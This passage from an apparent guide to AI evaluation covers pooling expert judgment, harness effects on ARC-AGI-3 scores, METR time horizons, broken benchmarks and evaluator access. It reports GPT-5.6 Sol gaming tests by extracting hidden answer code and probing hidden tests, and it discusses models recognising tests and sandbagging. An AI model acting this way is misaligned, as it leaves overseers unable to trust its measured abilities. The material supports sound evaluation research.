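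Experts often give ranges instead of single probabilities, and averaging the ends of those ranges can produce a range that none of them thinks likely. If one expert expects a model to pass the test in 2 to 4 months and another expects 20 to 24 months, averaging the ends gives 11 to 14 months. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that this method failed a standard test of statistical accuracy in 18 of 33 real elicitations because it produces overconfident ranges. Averaging the experts' full probability distributions avoids the problem, since the result still covers both the early and the late dates.

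### Cooke's classical model

An organiser who wants to weight experts unequally needs a basis for the weights. In the classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues first proposed in 1988, the weights come from a test. The experts answer seed questions from their own field, whose answers they don't know but the organiser does or soon will. For each question, an expert typically gives three numbers: a value she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a value she thinks has a 95% chance of being too high.

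These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The model measures how far her results depart from this pattern:

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where *N* is the number of seed questions, *sᵢ* the share of true answers that fell in band *i*, and *pᵢ* the expected share. The calibration score *C* is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by bad luck. (It comes from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

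An expert could do well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score, *I*. For a single question it is

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

where *rᵢ* is the share of a broad background range that lies in band *i*. The narrower the expert's ranges, the higher the score, which the organiser averages over the questions. The expert's weight is then proportional to

C × I if C is at least α, and 0 otherwise

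where α is a cut-off, usually the one that gives the combined panel its best score on the seed questions.

Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. For the first, the numbers of true answers in the four bands are 1, 4, 4 and 1, so *C* is about 0.83. For the second, they are 3, 2, 2 and 3. Six of the ten true answers fell outside the second expert's ranges, when only one should have, so *C* is about 0.002. Even if the second expert's information score is twice as high, the first receives more than 99% of the weight. Calibration therefore largely determines the weights, and information mainly separates experts whose calibration is similar.

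*Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than one-third of the individual experts in the same 33 elicitations were statistically accurate on this test.

### Does performance weighting work?

Colson and Cooke's 33 elicitations took place between 2006 and March 2015, each with a panel of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. When they scored the combined estimates by calibration multiplied by information, performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one elicitation. But this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours performance weighting.

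For a fairer comparison, they set the weights on 80% of each panel's seed questions and tested the result on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split of that size. Performance weighting now won in 26 of the 33 elicitations. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would occur about one time in a thousand. But the typical advantage of performance weighting, measured as the ratio between the two methods' scores, fell from 3.36 to 1.44, and in one elicitation, on San Diego, it lost at every size of split.

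The gain also came entirely from narrower ranges. On the questions held back for testing, performance weighting was about twice as informative as equal weighting, but its calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. Someone planning a budget may accept that trade-off. A government deciding whether a model could help to build a weapon has more to lose if the true value falls outside the range, so it might prefer the wider, better calibrated estimate from equal weighting.

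Critics have questioned whether performance weighting has any advantage. Robert Clemen set the weights with one seed question left out, tested them on that question, and repeated this for each question in turn. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 elicitations, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across a set of 28 elicitations, but none when they extended the set to 40.

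Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weights, and their combined estimate is 50%. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. The tester then scores the panel on the tail she removed. Likewise, when she removes a head, the combined chance of heads falls to 32% before she scores the panel on that head.

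The bias is real, but the example doesn't show how much of Lin and Cheng's result it explains. Cooke also has a stake in the answer because he invented the model. Almost all of this evidence concerns seed questions, because the true answers to the questions panels were set up to answer rarely become known. Performance weighting probably helps where there are enough good seed questions and at least one well-calibrated expert. Colson and Cooke found that its advantage depended more on the best expert's accuracy than on the panel's size.

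### Computer scientists rate AI on adult skills tests

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests how well people aged 16 to 65 can read and use maths in everyday life. In 2021, the OECD asked 11 computer scientists whether AI could answer the survey's 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions. They had two weeks to rate all the questions online, from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") to 100% ("Yes, AI can do it"). Few existing systems suited such a varied test, so the experts had to imagine what a research team could build from current techniques in one year with $1 million.

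Ten days later the experts met online for four hours. They had received their own ratings alongside the group's averages, and spent much of the meeting on the questions they disagreed on most. Afterwards they could change their ratings, but none of them did.

The experts mostly agreed on literacy. According to the OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*, at least two-thirds of those who took a side gave the same answer on 48 of the 57 questions. They reached that level of agreement on only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions, even after the OECD had added four specialists in mathematical reasoning. The majority view was that AI could solve about two-thirds of the numeracy test, but five of the 15 experts gave average ratings between 0% and 20%, and four gave averages between 80% and 100%.

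The experts disagreed mainly because they were answering different questions. One numeracy task was to work out from a salesperson's mileage log how much the company owed her for a trip. The optimists thought a team could train a system on similar tables. The pessimists doubted that a single system could do this and everything else in the test. The instructions specified one system per test, but some experts treated each task as a separate problem.

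The OECD then rewrote its instructions, added nine sample questions and asked the four specialists to describe the system they had in mind. They understood how general the system had to be, but their ratings diverged anyway. Some counted the progress they expected during the year of preparation, and others considered only existing techniques. All four still agreed that AI could not yet solve the numeracy test but soon would, which their ratings did not show. The combined figure for numeracy had likewise not shown how much the larger panel disagreed.

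An organiser should therefore look at the spread of the estimates before combining them. Two separate clusters often mean that the question is ambiguous. Forum AI, a company that turns experts' standards into automated checks of AI answers, describes a similar practice in its white paper *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026). The company treats persistent disagreement as a likely sign of an unclear definition and revises the definition. If experts still disagree for deeper reasons, a larger group considers the case and, if necessary, takes a majority vote. The vote gives the automated system one answer to learn from, but it loses the minority's view.

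Repeating the exercise can show how expert opinion changes. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) compares two panels that rated the same tests in 2016 and 2021. Each had 11 members, six of whom served on both. The share of literacy questions that the experts thought AI could answer rose by 25 percentage points to about 80%. The experts also predicted that AI would solve both tests completely by 2026. Anyone with access to the questions can now check this prediction by testing a current model, which would be better evidence than asking another panel.

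### The AI Capability Indicators

The OECD's later project, the AI Capability Indicators, is much broader. It compares AI with humans on nine abilities, from language to the handling of objects. The OECD published a trial version in June 2025. It says more than 50 experts worked on the indicators over five years, including a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists. Another 25 researchers reviewed the draft in late 2024.

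The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes a five-level scale for each human ability. Level 1 covers problems AI has already solved, such as finding information with Google Search, and level 5 covers every aspect of the ability. AI receives the highest level at which its performance is robust and reliable. The experts rely on benchmarks and competitions where these exist, and on their own judgement where they don't, as with much of creativity and social interaction.

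CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* reports that models such as GPT-4o received level 3 for language, partly because they still made things up, while robots received level 2 for handling objects. A minister can understand such a rating without knowing any benchmark. But a level is not a probability, so nobody can give the experts a Brier score for it. The level also describes AI as a whole, so a particular product may lack some of the abilities it implies.

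The ratings date from November 2024, so they are almost two years old as of October 2026. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026 and a monthly survey of experts, modelled on a panel of economists run by the University of Chicago. The OECD (2026) has also used the indicators to estimate which occupations are most exposed to AI, so outdated ratings could distort those estimates.

### From a benchmark score to a risk

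A panel can also help turn a benchmark score into an estimate of risk. The organiser divides the path to harm into stages, uses the benchmark score for the stage it measures, and asks the experts about the other stages.

Suppose that the firm's model gets 40% of its folders wrong. For the firm to file a seriously wrong tax return, its staff must also miss the error, and the error must be large. If one missed error in ten is large, and three experts put the chance that staff miss an error at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the risk for each folder is 0.8%, 2% or 3.6%:

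0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.008
0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.02
0.4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.036

Testing the model on another thousand folders would hardly narrow this range, because almost all the uncertainty is about the staff. Watching them check a few dozen totals would help much more.

Evaluators could assess the risk from hacking by combining a benchmark with expert estimates. The benchmark can show which challenges a model solves, and experts can estimate how many criminals would use it, how much more often they would succeed than with existing tools, and how much damage they would do. Each estimate must assume that the earlier stages have happened. For instance, when staff check totals for errors, they notice large errors more easily than small ones, so large errors may make up a much smaller share of the errors they miss than of all errors. An expert who overlooks this difference will exaggerate the risk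 from missed errors.

### Where pooling fails

Experts who read the same papers and talk to the same people tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. If *n* experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error, compared with that of a single expert, is

(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

If ten experts' errors have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average error is 0.55 times that of a single expert, so the panel is about as informative as 1.8 independent experts. At that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to no more than two. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI performance on all four benchmarks, so the average of the two groups' forecasts would also have been too low.

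Performance weights don't correct for shared sources, because the classical model scores each expert separately. Two people who take their views from the same newsletter can both receive high weights. The organiser can recruit people who rely on different kinds of evidence, such as test logs, trends in computing power and experience of using AI at work. She can also ask everyone to list their main sources, and give those with nearly the same list one share of the weight between them. The OECD found most of its new experts in 2021 by asking panel members to suggest others. This is a convenient way to find skilled people, but it may bring in more of the same views.

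Good seed questions are hard to find in a field that changes as fast as AI. A question about last year's benchmark scores mostly tests memory, and an expert who understood the chatbots of 2024 may misjudge the agents of 2026. Evaluators could supply unpublished results, as the workshop organisers in Australia and New Zealand did with experimental data. Organisers could also ask for forecasts of events in the next three months and wait for the answers, replacing old questions as the technology changes. If there are only a few seed questions, equal weights are safer, because Colson and Cooke found that weights based on few questions vary greatly. Forum AI tests its candidates on cases that it has already scored, but mainly to see how carefully they reason. Testing reasoning requires fewer known answers, but careful reasoners can still be badly calibrated.

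The experts who know most may not be allowed to explain their estimates. An engineer who has seen an unreleased model pass the firm's test might give a probability of 0.98 but be forbidden to say why, so the rest of the panel can only ignore her estimate or accept it blindly. A facilitator who has signed a confidentiality agreement could collect insiders' estimates separately and report the combined result both with and without them. Insiders' scores on earlier questions would help readers decide which result to believe. If there are only one or two insiders, the difference between the results would reveal their estimates, so it may be better for the whole panel to see the evidence in confidence.

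Finally, averaging can hide a minority view that is correct. If nine experts say 0.05 and one says 0.9, the average is 0.135, the geometric mean of odds gives 0.08 and the median is 0.05. The lone expert may be wrong, but when the question is whether AI can already do something, one confirmed demonstration outweighs any number of experts' doubts. The facilitator should therefore ask the experts with the most extreme estimates for their evidence before anyone revises, and arrange a test if one is possible.

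A forecast can't be tested until the outcome is known, but the organiser can keep each dissenter's estimate beside the combined one and score both then. An expert who is repeatedly right when the majority is wrong will earn more weight on later panels, as long as the organiser keeps inviting her.

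## Running tests whose results can be compared

When a panel can't agree whether AI can already do something, a test can settle the argument only if people agree on how to run it, because one model can get very different scores on the same tasks depending on the method.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the aim of each game and reach it in few moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

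ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses its Standard harness for models from every developer. That harness lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses the record of a long game so the model can still use it (compaction). ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

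| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

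The scores depend on how many moves the model needed compared with human players, so 62.7% does not mean that Astra finished 62.7% of the games. Reasoning effort hardly affected the scores with the Provider Adapter but affected them a great deal with the Standard harness, where Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize gives no margins of error, so a reader can't tell whether that odd result is luck.

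OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how a harness can make so much difference. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%. OpenAI's staff looked at its attempts and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the harness dropped the oldest part of this record once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

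OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, and it recommends that evaluators use its settings. But ARC Prize chose a plain harness because it exposes a model's weaknesses and treats all developers alike. The Standard score is therefore better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what customers get from OpenAI's own products.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is a common mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread, which TNW had also published, was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. With the Standard harness for both models, Astra scores 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

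### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Astra's two scores came from separate runs. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got three very different results from the same runs. It was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, or how long a task takes a person if the model completes it half the time. METR (2026) gave these estimates:

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
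|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards those attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

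Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a 20-hour task. It cheats in four, succeeds in four without cheating, and fails in the other two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The task is therefore longer than the model's 50% horizon under the first rule, but not under the other two. METR estimates the horizon from many tasks, but only a few of them are very long, so changing the results of those few can change the estimate a lot.

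The 11.3-hour figure measures what the model achieved by permitted means. It may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. The figure of more than 270 hours measures how long a task the model could get marked as correct by any means. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids counting them as either failures or successes, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval is very wide.

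METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

The rule also affects comparisons with earlier models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, which fell to about 6 after human reviewers disallowed successes gained by cheating. Someone who compared the unreviewed 13 hours with Sol's 11.3 would conclude that the newer model was worse.

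### How much the tester spends

A harness usually limits the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a fixed limit cuts off long tasks first, because they need more tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company's network, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

AISI has measured this effect on other tasks too. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when given more than 10 million tokens. On software tasks, success rates rose by about 25% when the budget went from one million to ten million. OpenAI notes that in AISI's network attack simulations, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest budget.

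AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it calculates time horizons for hacking. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that this keeps the results comparable, and that without the limit the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit is reasonable for following a trend from one model to the next, but the results would be a poor basis for judging what a determined criminal could do with the latest model.

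For a decision of that kind, the average cost of a success may be more useful than the success rate. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. A model that completes an attack in only 2% of attempts may still be dangerous, because at $50 an attempt, a success costs an average of $2,500. Some criminals would pay that, provided failed attempts did not give them away.

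### Leaked questions

A model may also get a question right because it saw the answer during training. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the most cited tests of programming, consists of 500 problems from public software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code as it stood before the repair, and must write a repair that passes tests it can't see. Both the descriptions and the original repairs are on the internet, where AI developers collect training data.

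OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for such leaks. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models for up to 15 turns per problem, trying to get them to repeat details they could only have learned in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced original fixes or exact wording from some of the problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

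This doesn't show how many points each model gained from memory. But OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, and that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. One of these required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not mention. The model recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced the setting.

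Models can also find answers during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder successor to SWE-bench, after some models copied solutions from the software projects' records of past changes.

### Faulty questions

Some benchmark questions are so badly designed that a correct answer fails. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need, such as a specific function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The tests for one problem covered three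 faults when its description mentioned only one.

Since 59.4% of the 138 problems is 82, at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark was faulty. A model that failed those 82 and solved every other problem would score 83.6%. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey, 88%, seemed too optimistic, but a model could have reached it only by passing some of the faulty tests, perhaps from memory.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. It retracted that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

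The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would earn only 70 points from them, so at least 10 of the 80.3 points came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes, so faults can raise a score as well as lower it.

Mathematics benchmarks have similar problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's very hard problems. The proportion was higher after human experts finished checking. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the new version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set, leaving 338.

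*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's digest of Epoch's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the models in broadly the same order. We would expect this if the errors had lowered all models' scores about equally. A benchmark with many errors may thus still rank models fairly well while giving a poor idea of how much mathematics any of them can do. Such a benchmark also makes forecasts harder to judge. AI Digest's participants came within a point of the best FrontierMath score for 2025, but that score was based on the uncorrected problems.

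### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it realizes it is being tested. Apollo, an outside evaluator, looked for this in GPT-5.5 by giving the model reason to think that high scores might lead OpenAI to delay its release or train the tested ability out of it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still answered every question correctly on two question sets and scored 99.6% on another task. But in 52% of the cases with this pressure, its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its honesty or values, compared with 0% of the cases without it.

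Apollo's result is reassuring about GPT-5.5's scores because the model apparently did not underperform deliberately. But a model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to be honest, so the result is weaker evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. AISI has found that models can sometimes underperform deliberately when testers instruct them to. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so the lack of a mention doesn't prove that the model was unaware of the test.

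### Luck

Even with a perfect harness and sound questions, a model may succeed in one attempt and fail in the next. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack three times, and a newer version of it did so in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder. Ten attempts per version are too few to establish that the newer one was twice as good.

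The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how uncertain such a success rate is. Its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *p* is the observed success rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If testers used this method over and over, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

For three successes in ten, the formula gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. For six in ten, it gives 0.572 ± 0.260, or about 31% to 83%. The intervals overlap from about 31% to 60%, so both versions could have the same true success rate, such as 45%.

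Two versions can differ in quality even when their intervals overlap, so it is worth checking the difference directly. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time. The newer version may well be better, but these results are weak evidence for it.

With 50 attempts each and the same success rates, the intervals would be about 19% to 44% and 46% to 72%, and the difference would be clear. But 50 attempts at tens of millions of tokens each are expensive. Recording how far each attempt got is a cheaper improvement. The earlier version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, which is more informative about its ability than three successes in ten, although some steps are much harder than others.

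These intervals also apply only to one simulated network. To judge hacking ability more generally, a tester needs many different tasks, and the results then depend partly on which tasks happen to be chosen. AISI accounts for this by recalculating each time horizon 1,000 times, each time with a new random selection from its tasks and runs. The spread of the results shows how much the horizon depends on the selection. But resampling doesn't help when the tasks are too easy. AISI's longest task in this set takes a person 12 hours, and because the best models nearly always succeed at the longest tasks, AISI can't tell how much longer a task they could complete.

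### What a central body could standardise

A central body could settle most of these differences before a test and publish the rest. Governments have begun to agree on how to do this. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for outside evaluators, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network has ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, and some of them also run joint tests.

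The guide tells evaluators to begin by stating the test's purpose and defining precisely what they want to measure. It recommends preregistration, in which they write, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start work on the model. A central body could use this preregistered protocol to fix the number of attempts, the budget and the treatment of cheating. METR had already fixed its rule for cheating when it tested Sol, so nobody can accuse it of choosing the 11.3-hour estimate because it liked the result. METR was still right to publish the other two estimates, because they show how much the result depends on the rule.

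The guide also suggests that evaluators use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, 70% to 80% to improve the instructions and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. The small firm with 200 folders of receipts might set aside 50 for the final score. If the model totals 30 of those correctly, its score is 60%, with an interval of about 46% to 72%. That score is fair but rather imprecise, which is why the guide treats the percentages as a starting point and says the number of questions in each group matters more.

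The International Network distinguishes between how a model produces its answers and how the evaluator marks them. Marking should always be the same for all models. The instructions and settings should also be the same if the aim is to compare models in identical conditions, but the evaluator may need to adapt them to each model to find out what it can do. A central body should usually test models with both a common harness and a best-effort one, and label the results clearly. ARC Prize now does this for ARC-AGI-3, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains what each harness does.

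**Hidden questions.** Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. In July, the American standards agency NIST (2026) launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme in which outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task to go with it. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them all on the same data with the same measures. It plans to publish a leaderboard that names each model and gives the uncertainty of each score.

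AITE is still very small. It began with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the tests as image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they provide little evidence about agents that write software or attack networks. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, but has set no dates for the later phases. Because participation is voluntary, a developer that expects a poor result can choose not to take part.

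When questions are hidden, outsiders can't spot mistakes in them, and most of the faulty FrontierMath problems were private. A central body could ask independent specialists to check its questions in confidence, and publish old questions when it replaces them. It also has to say who can see the hidden questions. Epoch AI, for example, discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems.

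Repeated submissions can inflate a developer's score even when the test questions stay secret. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model for the receipts test, each with a 60% chance of totalling any given folder correctly. On 50 hidden folders, the highest-scoring version will get about 73% on average, by luck. If the developer announces only that score, it will overstate the model's accuracy by about 13 points. The central body should therefore limit the number of submissions and publish every result.

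**Review of transcripts.** A transcript is the full record of what the model did during a test. METR would not have known from the scores alone how much Sol's results depended on cheating. The International Network advises evaluators to read transcripts, especially those of failed or strange attempts, which may show that the model misunderstood the instructions, refused the task or put a correct answer in the wrong format. If there are too many to read, another model can search them for cheating or for signs that the tested model recognised the test. People should check a sample of its findings, since it makes mistakes too.

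Reviewers may also discover that they weren't testing the model they thought they were. Companies that host the same model can run it with different limits on its memory, or in a compressed form that makes it less capable. The guide suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference.

**Full reporting of settings.** Combining the International Network's advice with OpenAI's, a central body should publish at least the following beside each score:

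- the purpose of the test and the version of the questions
- the exact version of the model, who hosted it and whether its safeguards were on
- the harness, including its instructions, tools and memory
- the reasoning effort and the limits on tokens, time, money and attempts
- the method of marking and the number of attempts affected by refusals, cheating or faulty questions
- the margin of error and how the evaluator calculated it

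Epoch AI already publishes much of this for FrontierMath. Its instructions limit the model to 1 million tokens, require it to answer once it has used 660,000, and list the software it may use. Anyone who gets a different score can check whether they ran the model under the same conditions.

The international guide covers automated tests with existing questions. Its one large omission is the special problems of testing agents, including those that arose with ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizons. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists matters the Network had not agreed on after its 2025 meeting in San Diego, including how flexible a report template should be and how much evaluators should disclose about dangerous capabilities. A central body would have to decide these matters itself.

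### Objections to uniform tests

One objection to a uniform test is that developers will train their models to pass it. The temptation grows as the score becomes more important to customers and governments. A developer might do this without cheating, for instance by training its model heavily on similar tasks. The score would then rise faster than the model's ability at other tasks.

Hiding the questions makes it harder to train a model for the test, but a developer who knows the type of question can still train for that type. The central body therefore needs to change the tasks themselves from time to time, not just their wording. Changing the tasks makes it harder to compare new models with old ones, unless the body also runs some of the old models on the new tasks. METR did this when it expanded its set of tasks, and Epoch did it for some notable models after correcting FrontierMath.

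The other objection is that a common harness misses what a model can do with better elicitation. Astra's results show how serious this can be, and that a common harness isn't necessarily neutral. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards that reasoning puts them at a disadvantage that another company's models may not share.

To compare models, OpenAI proposes using one shared harness or a small fixed set, chosen in advance to suit the models reasonably well. It mentions its own Codex software as a possible choice. Codex is open to inspection, but a central body would be unwise to make one company's harness the only standard for its competitors. A set with harnesses from several developers and at least one from outside the industry would be fairer.

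Testing every model on the same harness, or the same set of harnesses, can't replace a serious attempt to get the best out of each model. In the Claw-Eval study, scores at a low reasoning budget did not predict which model would gain more from a higher one, so a central body can't estimate a model's best score by adding a fixed number of points to its common score. It has to make the attempt for each model, and the highest score it gets is still only a lower bound on what the model can do.

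Best-effort results are hard to compare across models. If engineers spend a month on one model and a day on another, the difference in scores may reflect the engineers' time. The body should therefore publish how much work went into each best-effort result and avoid using these results to rank models. A firm choosing between two models to process its receipts should look mainly at the common test. The best-effort result matters more to a government deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards against hacking, since attackers will not limit themselves to the standard harness.

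Reporting both kinds of result costs more than reporting one, but less than testing every combination. The two runs behind Astra's headline scores cost about $45,000 in model use. All 12 runs in ARC Prize's table cost about $359,000.

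## What outside evaluators may see and publish

An evaluator who wants to find the best a model can do needs good access to it as well as a large budget. Many models refuse dangerous requests, so she may need a version that doesn't. She may also need to see the model's reasoning and the developer's own test results, and to have enough time to use them. The developer decides how much of this she gets and often has a say in what she publishes. Readers need to know these terms, because they limit what her findings can show.

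### From queries to staff interviews

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. Black-box access means sending queries and reading the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations and the ability to train it further. White-box access lets the evaluator see those calculations in full and alter them.

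Suppose an evaluator with access only to the public product is testing the model that the small firm wants to use for its receipts. She may find that it fails every folder with a visible card number, but she can't tell whether it is unable to total these folders or refuses to. Charnock and colleagues add that query limits may prevent her from making enough attempts for a reliable figure. Her results also come too late to influence the decision to release the model.

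Before release, a developer can give the evaluator a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has not trained to refuse, and switch off the filters that block some questions and answers. If this version totals the folders with card numbers, the model has the capability and the safeguards were hiding it. The raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works towards its answer, can show whether the model refused, misread a photograph or got stuck on the currency table. METR had roughly this access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up its Codex harness.

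All of this is still black-box access, and the evaluator learns only how the model answers the questions she thought to ask. Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. If the model prints a customer's full card number in one answer out of 10,000, an evaluator who runs 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of missing it.

Grey-box access can help with this. A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. An evaluator who can read these probabilities can multiply them to get the chance of a particular answer:

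P(answer) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the answer. She can now measure a chance of 1 in 10,000 without waiting for the event to happen. The method works less well if a harmful answer could be worded in thousands of different ways. It also works less well if the model reasons before it answers, because she then has to sample many lines of reasoning.

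Grey-box access may also let an outside evaluator train the model on last year's receipts. If a little training turns many failures into successes, the evaluator's earlier results understated what a determined user could achieve.

White-box access lets an evaluator look for abilities that a model hasn't shown in its answers. For example, when the model gives a wrong total, the evaluator might search its internal calculations for the right one. Finding it would suggest sandbagging. Such signs are hard to interpret, so they are mainly a reason for further tests. But Charnock and colleagues cite research in which white-box methods uncovered dangerous capabilities that queries had missed.

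Even full access to a model doesn't show how the developer made it. Training records might show that the 200 folders, or close copies of them, were in the training data, in which case a high score overstates the model's ability. Internal test reports can show how hard the company's staff tried and whether the company published only the results with safeguards on. Sometimes an evaluator gets much less than a report, as in one METR evaluation for which OpenAI attested only that METR's findings did not contradict its own.

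Staff interviews can reveal things that an evaluator would not know to request in writing. An engineer might mention that her team dropped a test after a bad result, or that an unreleased version does much better. The evaluator can then ask for the relevant records, since her remark alone isn't proof.

### Short testing windows

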